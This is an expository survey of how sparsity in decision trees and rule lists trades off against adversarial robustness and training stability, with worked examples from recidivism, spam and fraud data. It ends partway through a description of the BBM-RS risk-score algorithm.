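# Trade-offs among sparsity, robustness and stability in interpretable rule-based classifiers

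## Decision trees, rule lists and the properties at issue

A decision tree classifies a record by putting it through a series of tests and giving a prediction at the end of the path. A rule list uses an ordered series of if-then rules instead. Both are among the older tools of machine learning. CART, an algorithm that many people still use to grow trees, dates from 1984. People in lending, criminal justice and medicine are particularly interested in small trees and short lists because a loan officer or physician can read the whole model and see how it reached an answer.

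Small models may have two drawbacks. Someone who knows the model can sometimes change its prediction by altering one or two entries in a record. A slightly different set of training records can also produce a different model, which is awkward for a physician used to the earlier one. Researchers discuss these problems as "robustness" and "stability", but they do not all use the two terms in the same way.

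### One classifier in two forms

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, introduced CORELS, an algorithm that finds rule lists. They tried it on records from Broward County, Florida, published by the news organisation ProPublica, where the task is to predict whether a person will offend again within two years. One of the lists that CORELS returned has two rules and a default ("priors" are prior offences):

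```
if priors > 3                          then predict yes
else if male and juvenile crimes > 0   then predict yes
else                                        predict no
```

The same classifier, drawn as a tree:

```
priors > 3?
├─ yes: predict yes
└─ no:  male?
        ├─ no:  predict no
        └─ yes: juvenile crimes > 0?
                ├─ yes: predict yes
                └─ no:  predict no
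```

A man with two priors and one juvenile crime takes the "no" branch at the tree's first test and the "yes" branch at the second and third, reaching a leaf that predicts he will reoffend. In the list, the first rule does not apply to him but the second does, so the second gives the prediction and the later rules are not checked.

Any rule list can become a tree in this way. *Fairwashing* (2019), a paper on misleading explanations of models, compares the shape to a comb. Conversely, each path from a tree's root to a leaf becomes a rule whose conditions are the tests along the path. The translation can change the apparent size considerably. Ten rules with one condition each make a tree ten levels deep. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) cites Ronald Rivest's 1987 result that lists whose rules have at most *k* conditions can express everything that trees of depth *k* can, and more. A claim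 that a list and a tree are "the same size" therefore means little unless we know what was counted.

### What counts as small

The Broward tree has four leaves, three splits and a depth of three, where depth is the number of tests on the longest path. Written as a rule list, it has two rules plus a default, with at most two conditions per rule. Both forms use three distinct features.

A tree can be small when measured by depth but large when measured by leaves or features, and the reverse. A complete tree of depth three has eight leaves and seven splits, and may use seven different features, though any one record is tested on only three of them. A comb with eight leaves is seven levels deep. Depth limits the number of features on a single path but limits the number in the whole tree much less. The path is enough to explain why one applicant was refused, but an auditor who wants to know what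 the policy depends on needs the whole tree.

Blanquero, Carrizosa and colleagues (2020), in *Sparsity in Optimal Randomized Classification Trees*, draw a related distinction between local sparsity, which concerns how many features a single split uses, and global sparsity, which concerns how many the whole tree uses. Ordinary trees test one feature per split, so they have the best possible local sparsity. Their global sparsity tends to worsen as they get deeper, and the usual training methods do not control it well because they choose each split without regard to the features already used elsewhere in the tree.

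### Paying for each leaf

Most work on sparse trees trades size against training error in one formula. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, minimise

$$R(d) = \ell(d) + \lambda H(d)$$

where ℓ(*d*) is the share of training records that the tree *d* gets wrong, *H*(*d*) is its number of leaves, and λ is a small constant that the user picks. Angelino and colleagues use the same formula for lists, with the number of rules in place of the number of leaves.

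Splitting a leaf adds one leaf to the tree and λ to the objective. With λ = 0.01, a split lowers the objective only if it corrects, on balance, more than 1% of all the training records. For the 7,215 Broward records that Hu and colleagues used, that means at least 73 more correct predictions, or at least 37 with λ = 0.005, the value in their published example.

In an optimal tree, the final splits must pass the 1% test, but an earlier split can fail it. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is true, and all four combinations are equally common. A tree with a single leaf is wrong half the time, so its objective is 0.50 + 0.01 = 0.51. Splitting on either feature corrects no errors and raises the objective to 0.52. Splitting one of the two new leaves lowers it to 0.28, and splitting both lowers it to 0.04, with no errors left. Hu and colleagues prove that in any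 optimal tree, if a split gains less than λ, at least one of its two children must split further.

The same constant, λ, caps the size of the tree before training starts. An optimal tree has at most 1/(2λ) leaves, or 50 when λ = 0.01. Always predicting the more common label is wrong at most half the time, so a tree whose leaf penalties add up to more than one half cannot do better. Each leaf must also correctly classify at least a fraction λ of all records, so an optimal tree has no leaves that serve only a handful of unusual cases.

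Penalising splits is equivalent to penalising leaves when all splits are two-way, because such a tree always has one more leaf than it has splits, as *Branches* (2024) points out. *MurTree* (2020) penalises splits and traces the idea to the original CART book. A hard limit on depth is not equivalent to these penalties. According to *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021), most algorithms for optimal trees work under such a limit, although nobody knows the right depth in advance and a tree with fewer leaves is preferable even at a given depth. The limit can produce a worse tree when the algorithm must also fill every level. On a small benchmark called Monk1, Hu and colleagues compared their method, which penalises leaves, with BinOCT, which builds complete trees of a fixed depth. BinOCT returned a tree with two useless splits and 91% accuracy, while the leaf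 penalty led to a tree with 100% accuracy.

### Greedy and optimal training

CART and its relative C4.5 are greedy. They choose the root split that best separates the labels by some local score, divide the records, repeat the procedure on each part, and never revise earlier splits. If the first split is poor, later splits may serve only to undo it. In the example with two features and four combinations, neither possible first split improves the score, so a greedy method that requires an improvement stops at the root with an error of 50%.

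Optimal training searches for the tree with the lowest objective among all those allowed and proves that none is better. This is difficult because there are so many candidates. For ten yes-or-no features, Hu and colleagues count about 8.3 million rule lists with up to four rules and at most two conditions per rule, and about 9 × 10²⁰ trees of depth up to four. Solvers shorten the search by computing a lower bound on the objective of every tree that could be grown from a partial tree. If the bound is no lower than the objective of the best complete tree found so far, they discard all of those trees without examining them.

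*Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (Brita, van der Linden and Demirović, 2025) reports that most optimal methods do not scale past depth three. The paper's solver, ConTree, reaches depth four on data with continuous features. Its trees were on average 5% more accurate than CART's on test data under the same size limit. Hu and colleagues found that other methods' trees were often optimal or nearly optimal on the training data, so the gain from optimal training varies considerably between data sets.

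"Optimal" refers only to the training objective. A solver that minimises error plus a penalty on the number of leaves does not account for robustness or stability unless the objective also includes them.

### Altered inputs and budgets

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, define an adversarial example in the usual way, as a record *x* with label *y* that an attacker has altered by adding δ so that the classifier *f* gets it wrong, meaning *f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *y*. The alteration has to stay within a perturbation budget, since otherwise the attacker could swap in a different record. For yes-or-no features, Hsu, Chen and colleagues limit the number of features flipped (*L*₀). For continuous features, they limit either the straight-line length of the change (*L*₂) or the largest change to any single feature (*L*∞).

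Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered records that the classifier gets right. Adversarial accuracy is the share it gets right under every alteration within the budget. Adversarial accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because leaving a record unaltered is always within the budget. This limit is low when the data are hard to predict. The optimal tree that Hu and colleagues found for the Broward data at λ = 0.005 classifies 66.9% of the records correctly, so its adversarial accuracy on those data can't exceed 66.9% under any budget.

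Limiting the number of features an attacker can change leaves different people vulnerable than limiting the size of each change. Consider the test "priors > 3" and a man with nine priors. An attacker who may change one feature by any amount can move him across the threshold by setting his priors to zero. If the attacker may change every feature, but none by more than one unit, he can move only people with exactly three or four priors across the threshold. The size limit also requires a common scale, because one year of age and one prior offence are hardly the same amount of change.

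The way features are coded also affects what a flip represents. Angelino and colleagues sort the number of prior offenses into four categories (0, 1, 2–3 and more than 3). If each category becomes its own yes-or-no feature, moving a person from one category to another takes two flips, and a single flip produces an impossible record.

### When is a changed prediction an error?

Suppose changing a record from four priors to three changes the prediction from "yes" to "no". If somebody falsified the file, the person hasn't changed, and the original label should stand. If the altered record describes a different person who really has three priors, the right label is whatever is true of that person, and the new prediction may well be correct.

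Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, sets out both readings. Write *h* for the classifier, *c* for the true labelling, and *B*ρ(*x*) for all the inputs within a budget ρ of *x*. The constant-in-the-ball reading keeps the label of the original record, and the risk is

$$\Pr_x\big[\exists z \in B_\rho(x): h(z) \neq c(x)\big]$$

The exact-in-the-ball reading uses the true label of the altered record:

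$$\Pr_x\big[\exists z \in B_\rho(x): h(z) \neq c(z)\big]$$

The two formulas differ by one letter but can give very different risks for the same classifier. In Gourdeau's example, the true labelling is a decision list: if feature A holds, "no"; otherwise, if feature B holds, "yes"; and so on. Suppose every combination of features is equally likely. Whenever B holds, flipping A changes the label, and B holds half the time. If an attacker can flip one feature, a classifier that has learned this list perfectly has a constant-in-the-ball risk of at least one half, although its exact-in-the-ball risk is zero. As the number of features the attacker can flip grows, minimising constant-in-the-ball risk comes to favour a classifier that gives every input the same answer.

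In practice, the exact reading requires the true labels of records that nobody collected. Hsu and colleagues adopt the constant reading for that reason, and according to Gourdeau most of the literature does too, although she builds her own theory on the exact reading. Under the constant reading, low adversarial accuracy on tabular data may mean that the classifier is brittle, or that the true label changes within the budget and the measure counts correct predictions as errors.

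### Changes in the training data and in the population

Stability concerns how much a model changes when its training data change, whereas an attacker alters the input to a fixed model. Peter Turney's technical note *Bias and the Quantification of Stability* describes how he encountered instability while using decision trees to find the causes of low yield in a manufacturing process. The engineers had good reasons to think that the causes were fairly constant. When different batches of data from the same process produced radically different trees, the engineers lost confidence in the trees, even after Turney and his colleagues showed them that the predictions were accurate.

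| Property | What changes | What one compares |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | The features of a record, within a budget | The prediction with the correct label |
| Structural stability | The training data, slightly | The two learned trees or lists |
| Prediction stability | The training data, slightly | The two models' predictions on the same inputs |
| Algorithmic stability | One training example, removed or replaced | The two models' losses |
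| Robustness to distribution shift | The population that new records come from | One fixed model's accuracy before and after |

The Broward lists show why structure and predictions need separate entries. Angelino and colleagues divided the data into ten parts and trained CORELS ten times, leaving out a different part each time. At λ = 0.01 they got five different lists. Three runs put priors first and male juvenile offenders second, and two put the same two rules in the opposite order. Both rules predict "yes", so their order doesn't affect any prediction. Another pair of lists also differs only in order, so the five lists amount to three distinct classifiers.

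Turney objects to structural measures of stability because they can count logically equivalent trees as different. He defines stability as the probability that two models trained on separate samples from the same process assign a random input to the same class. Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, call such measures "semantic" and instead use a distance between the trees' structures. Their motivating case is a physician whose model changes notably after retraining on a larger set of patients. Knowing that most of the predictions are the same would do little to reassure her if the reasons for them had changed.

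Agreement also depends on where the random inputs come from. Turney prefers to draw them uniformly from all possible combinations of values, including ones that rarely occur in practice. If two features nearly always go together in the population, a tree that uses one and a tree that uses the other will agree on almost every real record, and only artificial records reveal that the models differ.

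Algorithmic stability, as used in learning theory, is a bound on how much the loss can change when one training example is removed or replaced. The bound must hold in the worst case for uniform stability, but only on average for hypothesis stability. *Stability of decision trees and logistic regression* (2019) states a hypothesis stability bound for trees in terms of their number of leaves. With two classes and 0–1 loss, the loss on a record changes exactly when the prediction does, so hypothesis stability is close to prediction stability for a very small change in the data, measured on records from the population. It does not limit how much the trees' structure can differ.

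Distribution shift is a change in the population a model is applied to, without an attacker or any retraining. If a county with many more defendants under 21 adopts the Broward tree, for example, the tree's error rate may change because the mix of people is different. The word "stable" can mislead here because papers define it differently. Hsu and colleagues use it for sets of models that remain near-optimal under a small shift in the population, and treat algorithmic stability separately. Bertsimas and Digalakis reserve it for models that small changes in the data do not much affect, and call a model "robust" when it is protected against noise and uncertainty in the data.

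### Two cases where the properties come apart

When Angelino and colleagues raised the CORELS penalty to λ = 0.02, all ten training runs returned the same list: if priors > 3, predict "yes"; otherwise predict "no". This is a weak test of structural stability because any two of the ten training sets share eight-ninths of their records, but the same test had produced five different lists at λ = 0.01. Because the list uses only one feature, an attacker who can change one feature can reverse every prediction, so the list's adversarial accuracy under that budget is zero. Hsu and colleagues prove a more general result about short lists. The list does better if the attacker can change each feature by at most one unit, since that can't reverse the prediction for someone with no priors or with nine.

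A model can come out the same every time it is retrained and still be a poor one. *Optimal Survival Trees* (2020), which covers trees that predict the time until an event, notes that a greedy tree of depth one may choose the same split every time on data that call for a depth of three. In its simulations, models trained on 100 or 200 records were more stable but less accurate than models trained on 500.

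For the opposite case, imagine two blood measurements, each on a scale from 0 to 1, that both rise in some disease. On either measurement, 99% of the sick are above 0.7 and 99% of the healthy are below 0.3. The remaining 1% are on the wrong side, but they are different patients for each measurement. A tree with one split near 0.5 on either measurement has a clean accuracy of 99%. If an adversary can change each measurement by at most 0.1, the tree's adversarial accuracy is also 99%, because no patient is close enough to the threshold to cross it.

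The tree uses whichever measurement happens to have fewer strays in the training sample, so about half of all retrainings will change the tree. Turney describes the same mechanism in C4.5 with two highly correlated features. Bertsimas and Digalakis attribute instability in general to this situation, in which many models predict about equally well and a slight change in the data switches the choice from one to another. Leo Breiman called it the Rashomon effect. The two trees agree on 98% of real patients but on only 50% of inputs drawn, as Turney recommends, uniformly from all pairs of values. Both trees are robust only to small changes, since an attacker who may rewrite one measurement entirely can defeat either.

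## Why short rule lists are easy to attack

Adding rules to a list like the one-rule Broward list can give only limited protection against an attacker. Hsu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the damage an attacker can do to a rule list, and the bound does not include the list's length. Size here means both the number of rules and the number of conditions per rule, which matter in different ways.

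### What the theorem assumes

All features and labels are yes-or-no. Records with label 1 are positives, and those with label 0 are negatives. Each rule has at most *l* conditions, which must all hold for the rule to apply. A rule "catches" a record if it is the first rule that applies to it, and the default rule catches the remaining records. Every rule, including the default, predicts the more common label among the training records it catches.

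We assume that the first rule predicts 0, since we can swap the names of the labels if it predicts 1. Let *I* be the position of the first rule that predicts 1. Of the *n* records, *n*₊ are positive, and the rules before position *I* capture *n̄*₊ of these. The list already misclassifies these *n̄*₊ records because every rule before position *I* predicts 0.

The attacker knows the list and may flip up to *l* + *I* − 1 features in each record, or only one if *l* = 1. The attack succeeds if the prediction differs from the record's original label, which is the constant-in-the-ball reading. Under these premises, the attack raises the error rate by at least

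$$\frac{n_+ - \bar n_+}{n}$$

This is the share of all records that are positives and get past the opening run of rules that predict 0.

### A worked attack

Take 100 records and a list with one condition per rule:

```
if x1         then predict 0
else if x2    then predict 1
else               predict 0
```

| Rule | Negatives caught | Positives caught | Errors before the attack | Errors after one flip |
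|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (predict 0) | 15 | 5 | 5 | at least 5 |
| 2 (predict 1) | 5 | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Default (predict 0) | 30 | 5 | 5 | 35 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 15 | at least 85 |

The attacker leaves the 15 existing errors alone. He switches x1 on for each of the 40 positives in rule 2, so that rule 1 predicts 0, and switches x2 on for each of the 30 negatives in the default, so that rule 2 predicts 1. That makes 85 errors, not counting the 15 negatives in rule 1. Switching x1 off sends those records to rule 2, which misclassifies any that have x2 on.

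Errors have risen by at least 70, but the theorem guarantees a rise of only (50 − 5)/100, or 45 errors. The proof in the paper's appendix shows where the other 25 went. Let rule *k* catch *a*ₖ negatives and *b*ₖ positives. After the attack, every record from rule *I* onwards is wrong, and so are the positives that earlier rules caught:

$$\text{errors after} \ge \sum_{k<I} b_k + \sum_{k\ge I}(a_k+b_k)$$

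Before the attack, the list made the same errors in the rules before *I*, but from *I* onwards it misclassified only the minority in each rule. The number of errors therefore rises by at least the sum of the majorities from rule *I* onwards, which is 40 + 30 = 70 here. The proof then replaces each majority with the number of positives in that rule, which is never larger, giving a lower bound of *n*₊ − *n̄*₊, or 40 + 5 = 45. This doesn't change the contribution from rule 2, where the positives are the majority, but it reduces the default's contribution by 25, from 30 to 5.

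### How many flips it takes

One flip is enough when every rule has a single condition. Switching on the first rule's condition makes the list predict 0 for any record. Switching on rule *I*'s condition makes the list predict 1 for any record that matched none of the earlier rules. This second flip cannot trigger an earlier rule, because an earlier rule with the same condition would have left rule *I* with no records to match.

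For a longer rule *I*, the attacker may have to flip *l* features, and those flips can trigger one of the *I* − 1 rules before it. To avoid this, he can find a record that rule *I* catches and copy its values for every condition in rule *I* and for one condition that the record fails in each earlier rule. This changes at most *l* + *I* − 1 features.

This recipe works on every negative, including those that the rules before *I* catch, and *l* flips can send any positive to rule 1. So an attacker with the full *l* + *I* − 1 flips can make every prediction wrong, which is much worse than the rise the theorem guarantees. The theorem is more informative when *l* = 1 and the attacker has a single flip.

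The version of the paper from November 2025 allowed only one flip for every list, however many conditions its rules had. That claim is false, as this list shows:

```
if A and B    then predict 0
else if C     then predict 1
else if D     then predict 1
else               predict 0
```

Suppose 49 negatives have only A and B, 49 positives have only C and D, one more positive has only D, and one more negative has none of the four. The list makes no errors on these records. One flip per record produces two errors, on the last two records, whereas according to the earlier version it should produce at least 50. If the attacker removes A from one of the 49 negatives, the record falls through to the default, which also predicts 0. If the attacker removes C from one of the 49 positives, the record still has D, so the next rule predicts 1. The ICML 2026 version allows three flips for this list, and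 two are enough to defeat it.

### Longer lists are not always safer

A much shorter list also classifies these 100 records perfectly: if D, predict 1; otherwise predict 0. A single flip, of D, reverses its prediction on any record, so its adversarial accuracy is 0%, against 98% for the longer list. An algorithm that penalises rules, such as CORELS, will choose the short list, because neither list makes a training error and the longer one's penalty is 2λ higher. The sparsity penalty directly causes this loss of robustness, because it removes the extra rules and conditions, which protect the longer list but do not improve its clean accuracy.

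The theorem does not show that short lists are easier to attack, since its bound applies to lists of any length. If every rule has only one condition, an attacker can trigger the first rule for any record and so make the list misclassify every positive. The list's adversarial accuracy then can't exceed the share of negatives, which is the accuracy of predicting 0 for everyone. This limit holds even for a list of fifty such rules. The longer list in the example withstood the attack because its first rule needed two conditions and because one of its rules backed up another.

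The two-rule Broward list has a little of this backup. If someone deletes the prior offences of a man who also has a juvenile record, the second rule still predicts "yes", whereas the one-rule list that CORELS found with a larger penalty would predict "no". But setting "priors > 3" to true makes the two-rule list predict "yes" for anybody, so every correct "no" is open to attack.

Hsu and colleagues conclude from their theorem that balanced data sets are unlikely to permit robust models. This is right for lists of single-condition rules when the attacker can choose any flip, but it is too strong as a general statement. The data in the counterexample are evenly balanced, and the longer list withstands one flip on 98% of them.

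### What counts as one flip

Yes-or-no features in tabular data often come from thresholds on numbers. Suppose a lender's rule list tests whether income exceeds $50,000. An applicant who earns $49,900 could flip this feature by working an evening of overtime, while one who earns $12,000 would need forged payslips or a different job. In the theorem, each change counts as one flip. The original labels also stay fixed, so if the second applicant finds a job that pays $60,000, a switch from "refuse" to "approve" still counts as an error.

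The guarantee is also weak when positives are rare. For example, a rule list might classify 1,000 card payments, 30 of them fraudulent. Rule 1 clears 100 legitimate payments. Rule 2 flags 20 frauds and 5 legitimate payments. The default clears the remaining 865 legitimate payments and 10 frauds. The theorem guarantees only that the error rate rises by at least three percentage points. The full attack, with one condition per rule, raises the number of errors from 15 to 900, mostly by making legitimate payments look fraudulent.

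The figure of 900 is also unrealistic, because few people want their honest payments blocked. If only fraudsters attack, to get their own payments through, all 20 detected frauds escape and the error rate rises from 1.5% to 3.5%. The list then catches no fraud, although it still classifies 96.5% of payments correctly. For a detector, the share of attacks that get through is a more useful measure than the overall error rate.

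### Heavy weights in spam and malware filters

Spam-filtering researchers made a similar argument about linear classifiers long before the theorem. A linear filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in an email, and blocks the email if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose ten words indicate spam and a typical spam email contains all ten. A filter that puts a weight of 1 on just one of them and blocks emails that score above 0.5 fails as soon as the spammer drops that word. With the same threshold, a filter that gives each of the ten words a weight of 0.1 is just as accurate on unaltered emails of this kind, but the spammer has to drop five words to evade it.

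Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, built a training method on this idea. It searches for the weights that perform best when an adversary deletes from each training record the *K* features that most support the correct answer. They tested it on artificial data with 20 features, one much more informative than the rest. As they deleted that feature from more of the test records, the error rose for a standard support vector machine (SVM), a common type of linear classifier, but stayed roughly constant for the new method. On 5,000 emails from one author's mailbox, the method did better than the SVM until about 20 words were missing. Beyond that, neither did better than always predicting the more common class.

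In *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, Dekel and Shamir (2008) state that sparsity makes a classifier more susceptible to an adversary who corrupts features. They cap the largest weight during training, which tends to spread the classifier's reliance over many features.

Dropping features can also make a spam filter easier to evade. Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, point out that a spammer can write "cash" for "money", or misspell a word, and keep the message intact. If the filter has kept only "money" as a feature, the spammer can evade it this way with almost no effort. They trained four kinds of classifier on the Enron emails, using between 5 and 1,000 words out of a pool of 3,000, and simulated an attacker. The number of words that gave the lowest error tended to be larger with the attacker than without.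 They also trained linear classifiers against simulated attackers, with a penalty that favours sparse weights. When they allowed the attackers more attempts, the classifiers used more features.

One of their remedies instead merges interchangeable words into a single feature, such as "contains money or cash", which leaves the classifier with fewer features. On the Enron data, this often did better under attack than two methods designed for adversarial settings, but it did relatively poorly on another spam collection. Having few features is less of a problem if the attacker has no easy substitute for any of them.

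### When sparse weights help

The case for spreading the weights depends on the budget. If the attacker can make a total change of ε, divided among the features as he likes, his best move is to spend it all on the feature with the largest weight. The score moves by at most

$$\varepsilon \max_j |w_j|$$

If he can instead change every feature by up to ε, the score moves by at most

$$\varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|$$

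The first limit favours even weights. The second, which allows small changes to every feature, favours a small sum of absolute weights, and penalising that sum is a standard way to produce sparse classifiers. Earlier work on robust optimisation had established this correspondence between attacks and penalties. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, use it to choose a penalty that suits the attack.

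Demontis and colleagues then tested attacks on a few features at a time, using a spam collection with 200 word features and a set of PDF files described by counts of 114 keywords. SVMs with a cap on the largest weight lost accuracy most gradually as the attacker changed more features. A compromise penalty, which mixes the cap with the sparse penalty, made classifiers much sparser while keeping them reasonably secure, at least on these two problems and with 500 training records in each run.

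*Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection* (2018) describes the published findings on reducing the number of features as contradictory. Part of the disagreement may come from grouping different operations together. Principal component analysis, which improved robustness in one of the studies the paper cites, replaces the original features with a few weighted mixtures of them. The classifier then has few inputs but still relies on many of the original features, so it is not sparse in the sense that matters to someone reading a rule list.

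### From weights to paths

None of these experiments on filters included a decision tree or a rule list, but the general point applies to both. If a prediction depends on one feature, an attacker needs to change only that feature. Spreading reliance over many features works differently in a tree, however. In a linear filter, every feature can contribute to the score of every record, whereas a tree classifies each record using only the features on one path, so splits elsewhere don't affect that record's prediction.

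The depth of a tree's leaves limits how many flips it can withstand. With yes-or-no features, an attacker can send a record to any leaf with at most one flip for each test on the path to it. If the shallowest leaf that predicts 0 is two tests deep, two flips are enough to misclassify every positive record. A tree of depth three that predicts both labels can't withstand three unrestricted flips on any record, even if it uses seven different features. Limiting depth therefore also limits this kind of robustness, and limiting the number of leaves has a similar effect because backup tests need leaves of their own.

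The linear argument applies less well to small changes in continuous features. Any change to a feature with a nonzero weight changes a linear model's score, whereas a tree's prediction can change only if a feature crosses a threshold. That is why the one-split tree on blood measurements withstood small changes.

### Features the attacker cannot change

Real attackers can't change every feature. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Feature Conservation in Adversarial Classifier Evasion*, describe evasion as changing behaviour to look benign while preserving the malicious function, and some features may be necessary to that function. In Dekel and Shamir's setup, each feature has a value, and the adversary may corrupt any set of features whose total value stays within a limit. Giving a necessary feature a value above that limit prevents the adversary from corrupting it.

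This is the best reply to the argument that short models are fragile. We can compare the two-rule list from the worked example with a one-rule list that predicts 0 if x1 is true and 1 otherwise. The one-rule list gets 5 of the first 20 records wrong and 35 of the other 80.

| What the attacker may flip | Errors, two rules | Errors, one rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 40 |
| x2 only | 85 | 40 |
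| x1 only | 55 to 70 | 100 |
| Either, but only one | 85 to 100 | 100 |

If the attacker can't change x1, the shorter list has 60% adversarial accuracy, compared with 15% for the longer one, because it leaves out x2, the only feature the attacker could change. But it makes 25 more errors when there is no attack, and it fails completely if the attacker can change x1. The number of features in a model is therefore a poor guide to its safety unless we also know which features they are.

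Sometimes an attacker can change a feature in only one direction. In the PDF experiment, Demontis and colleagues let the attacker add keywords but not remove them, because removing one can break the file. Under this restriction, their usual measure of how evenly a classifier spreads its weights was a poor guide to security. The SVM with the compromise penalty had less even weights than a standard SVM but was more secure.

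A rule list can be made robust to an attacker who can add keywords to a file but not remove them. Suppose every rule has the form "if this keyword is present, predict malicious", and the default is "benign". Adding keywords can then never turn a "malicious" prediction into a "benign" one, however short the list is. A single rule at the top that predicts "benign" when some keyword is present would remove this protection, because the attacker could add that keyword to any file.

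The features an attacker can change depend on who the attacker is. A defendant in Broward County can't change his age or delete a conviction from the court's records, so he can do little to manipulate a rule list based on those features. A clerk who types the records into the system can alter either one.

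## When a small tree can also be robust

The one-split tree on blood measurements withstood small changes because no patient was close enough to its threshold. This robustness depends partly on the patients. If two people have nearly the same measurements but different diagnoses, an attacker can make one look like the other, and no classifier can reliably get both right. Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, ask what follows if the data contain no such pairs. They call data *r*-separated if examples with different labels are at least 2*r* apart, where distance is the largest difference between two examples in any one feature.

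### What separation guarantees

If an attacker can change every feature by less than *r*, the altered records they can produce from an example fill a box around it. When boxes around examples with different labels don't overlap, a classifier can give every point in a box the label of the example at its centre. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, does this, so its adversarial accuracy on those examples is 100%. If the whole population is separated in this way, an accurate and robust classifier exists for new records too.

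That classifier may have to be large. Take four examples at positions 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on a single feature, with labels 0, 1, 0 and 1. Neighbours are 0.2 apart, so *r* is 0.1. A tree with thresholds at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 gets all four right and withstands any change smaller than 0.1. A tree with one threshold gets at most three right, for instance by predicting 0 below 0.2 and 1 above it, which is wrong for the example at 0.5. A tree with two thresholds also gets at most three right, because it has only three leaves and two neighbours with different labels must share one.

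With a penalty of λ per leaf, the two-leaf tree has an objective of 0.25 + 2λ and the four-leaf tree has 4λ, so an optimal solver returns the smaller tree once λ exceeds 0.125. The smaller tree's adversarial accuracy is 75%. It misclassifies the other 25% of examples even without perturbation, and perturbation adds no errors because its threshold is as far from the nearest examples as any threshold in the larger tree.

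### How large the tree may have to be

A training set is *r*-separated if any two examples with different labels differ by at least 2*r* in some feature. Moshkovitz and colleagues prove that when each of *d* features runs from −1 to 1, every such set has a tree of depth at most 6*d*/*r* that makes no training errors. They place evenly spaced thresholds along each feature, with gaps of at least *r* but less than 2*r*, so some threshold separates any two examples with different labels. A tree that tests every threshold on every feature therefore never puts both labels in the same leaf. Each feature needs at most 6/*r* thresholds, which gives the depth bound.

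This bound is loose because a tree can locate a value among the thresholds by repeated halving. With ten features and *r* = 0.1, the bound allows a depth of 600, while halving needs a depth of only 40. But the thresholds can divide the space into as many as 14¹⁰ cells, or about 290 billion. This maximum number of cells doesn't depend on the number of training examples, but it grows exponentially with the number of features.

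Moshkovitz and colleagues say that this tree's robustness is clear from its construction, but they do not prove it. Its robustness depends on what it predicts in cells that contain no training examples. If the thresholds are exactly *r* apart, no cell can lie within less than *r*/2 of two examples with different labels, because those examples would be less than 2*r* apart in every feature. If each empty cell gets the label of its nearest example, the tree therefore withstands any change smaller than *r*/2. If the empty cells get arbitrary labels, a tiny change may alter the prediction for an example right beside a threshold.

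Some separated data need an exponentially large tree. One example is the data set that contains every combination of *d* features with values −1 or 1, labeled by whether the number of 1s is odd. This extends the two-feature example on which greedy training failed. Any two examples differ by 2 in some feature, so *r* is 1, the largest value possible on this scale. At any node whose path has tested fewer than *d* features, the two labels are equally common, so a prediction there is right half the time, and only a leaf that isolates a single example does better. Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that a tree with accuracy 0.5 + γ must have a size of at least γ2ᵈ. For 20 features and an accuracy of 60%, that is more than 100,000.

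The limit on the range of the features matters too. In another of their constructions, small groups of four examples lie along a diagonal at (1, −1), (2, −2) and so on, each with two positives just above the diagonal and two negatives just below it. The diagonal separates the labels, and the gap between them stays the same however long the row is. But a split on either coordinate only cuts the row into two shorter rows, each with about equal numbers of both labels. If the row is long enough, a tree of any fixed size does barely better than chance.

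### Data that a weighted sum can separate

To get smaller trees, Moshkovitz and colleagues make a stronger assumption. They suppose that some feature weights, whose absolute values add up to 1, make the weighted sum of the features at least γ for every positive example and at most −γ for every negative one. The number γ is the margin. Data with margin γ are also γ-separated, because the sums for examples with different labels differ by at least 2γ, and changing every feature by at most *t* moves the sum by at most *t*.

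Under this assumption, there is always a single feature that predicts better than chance. To see why, suppose we reverse every feature with a negative weight, so that a higher value always favours the positive label. We then pick a feature at random, with probability equal to its weight, and use it as the prediction. If the features take only the values −1 and 1, this prediction is correct with probability at least (1 + γ)/2 on every example. Some feature must therefore be at least this accurate on the whole training set, even if some examples count more than others. For continuous features, we also pick the threshold at random and get almost the same bound.

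For example, if the label is the majority vote of three yes-or-no features, the margin is 1/3, so some feature must match the label at least two-thirds of the time. When all eight combinations are equally common, each feature matches it 75% of the time. In the odd-or-even example, no feature matches the label more than 50% of the time, and no weighted sum separates the labels.

An older theorem by Michael Kearns and Yishay Mansour turns this small advantage into a tree. It implies that a greedy algorithm of the CART type reaches an error of ε with a tree of size

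$$(1/\varepsilon)^{O(1/\gamma^2)}$$

where *O* hides a constant factor. The number of features doesn't appear in the formula, but it can come back through the margin. A majority vote among *d* features has a margin of only 1/*d*, so the exponent grows with *d*². Even with γ = 1/3 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a billion if we ignore the hidden constant. It helps to explain why greedy splitting makes progress on such data, but a tree of that size is not one that anybody could read.

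The tree may not be robust either. The two subtrees below the root can be completely different, so a record that crosses the root's threshold may fall under an unrelated set of rules.

### A scorecard in place of a tree

Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore turn to a different readable model, the risk score. It gives a record points for each condition that it meets, and predicts "yes" if the total is high enough. Their algorithm, BBM-RS, builds one as follows:

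1. Orient the features so that higher values favour the positive label.
2. Lower every feature of each positive example by τ, and raise every feature of each negative example by τ.
3. Find the condition of the form "this feature is at least this threshold" that classifies the largest weighted share of these shifted examples correctly.
4. Add the condition to the score with one point, reweight the examples, and repeat for up to *T* rounds. A condition chosen twice is worth two points.
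5. Predict "positive" if a record earns at least half of the available points.

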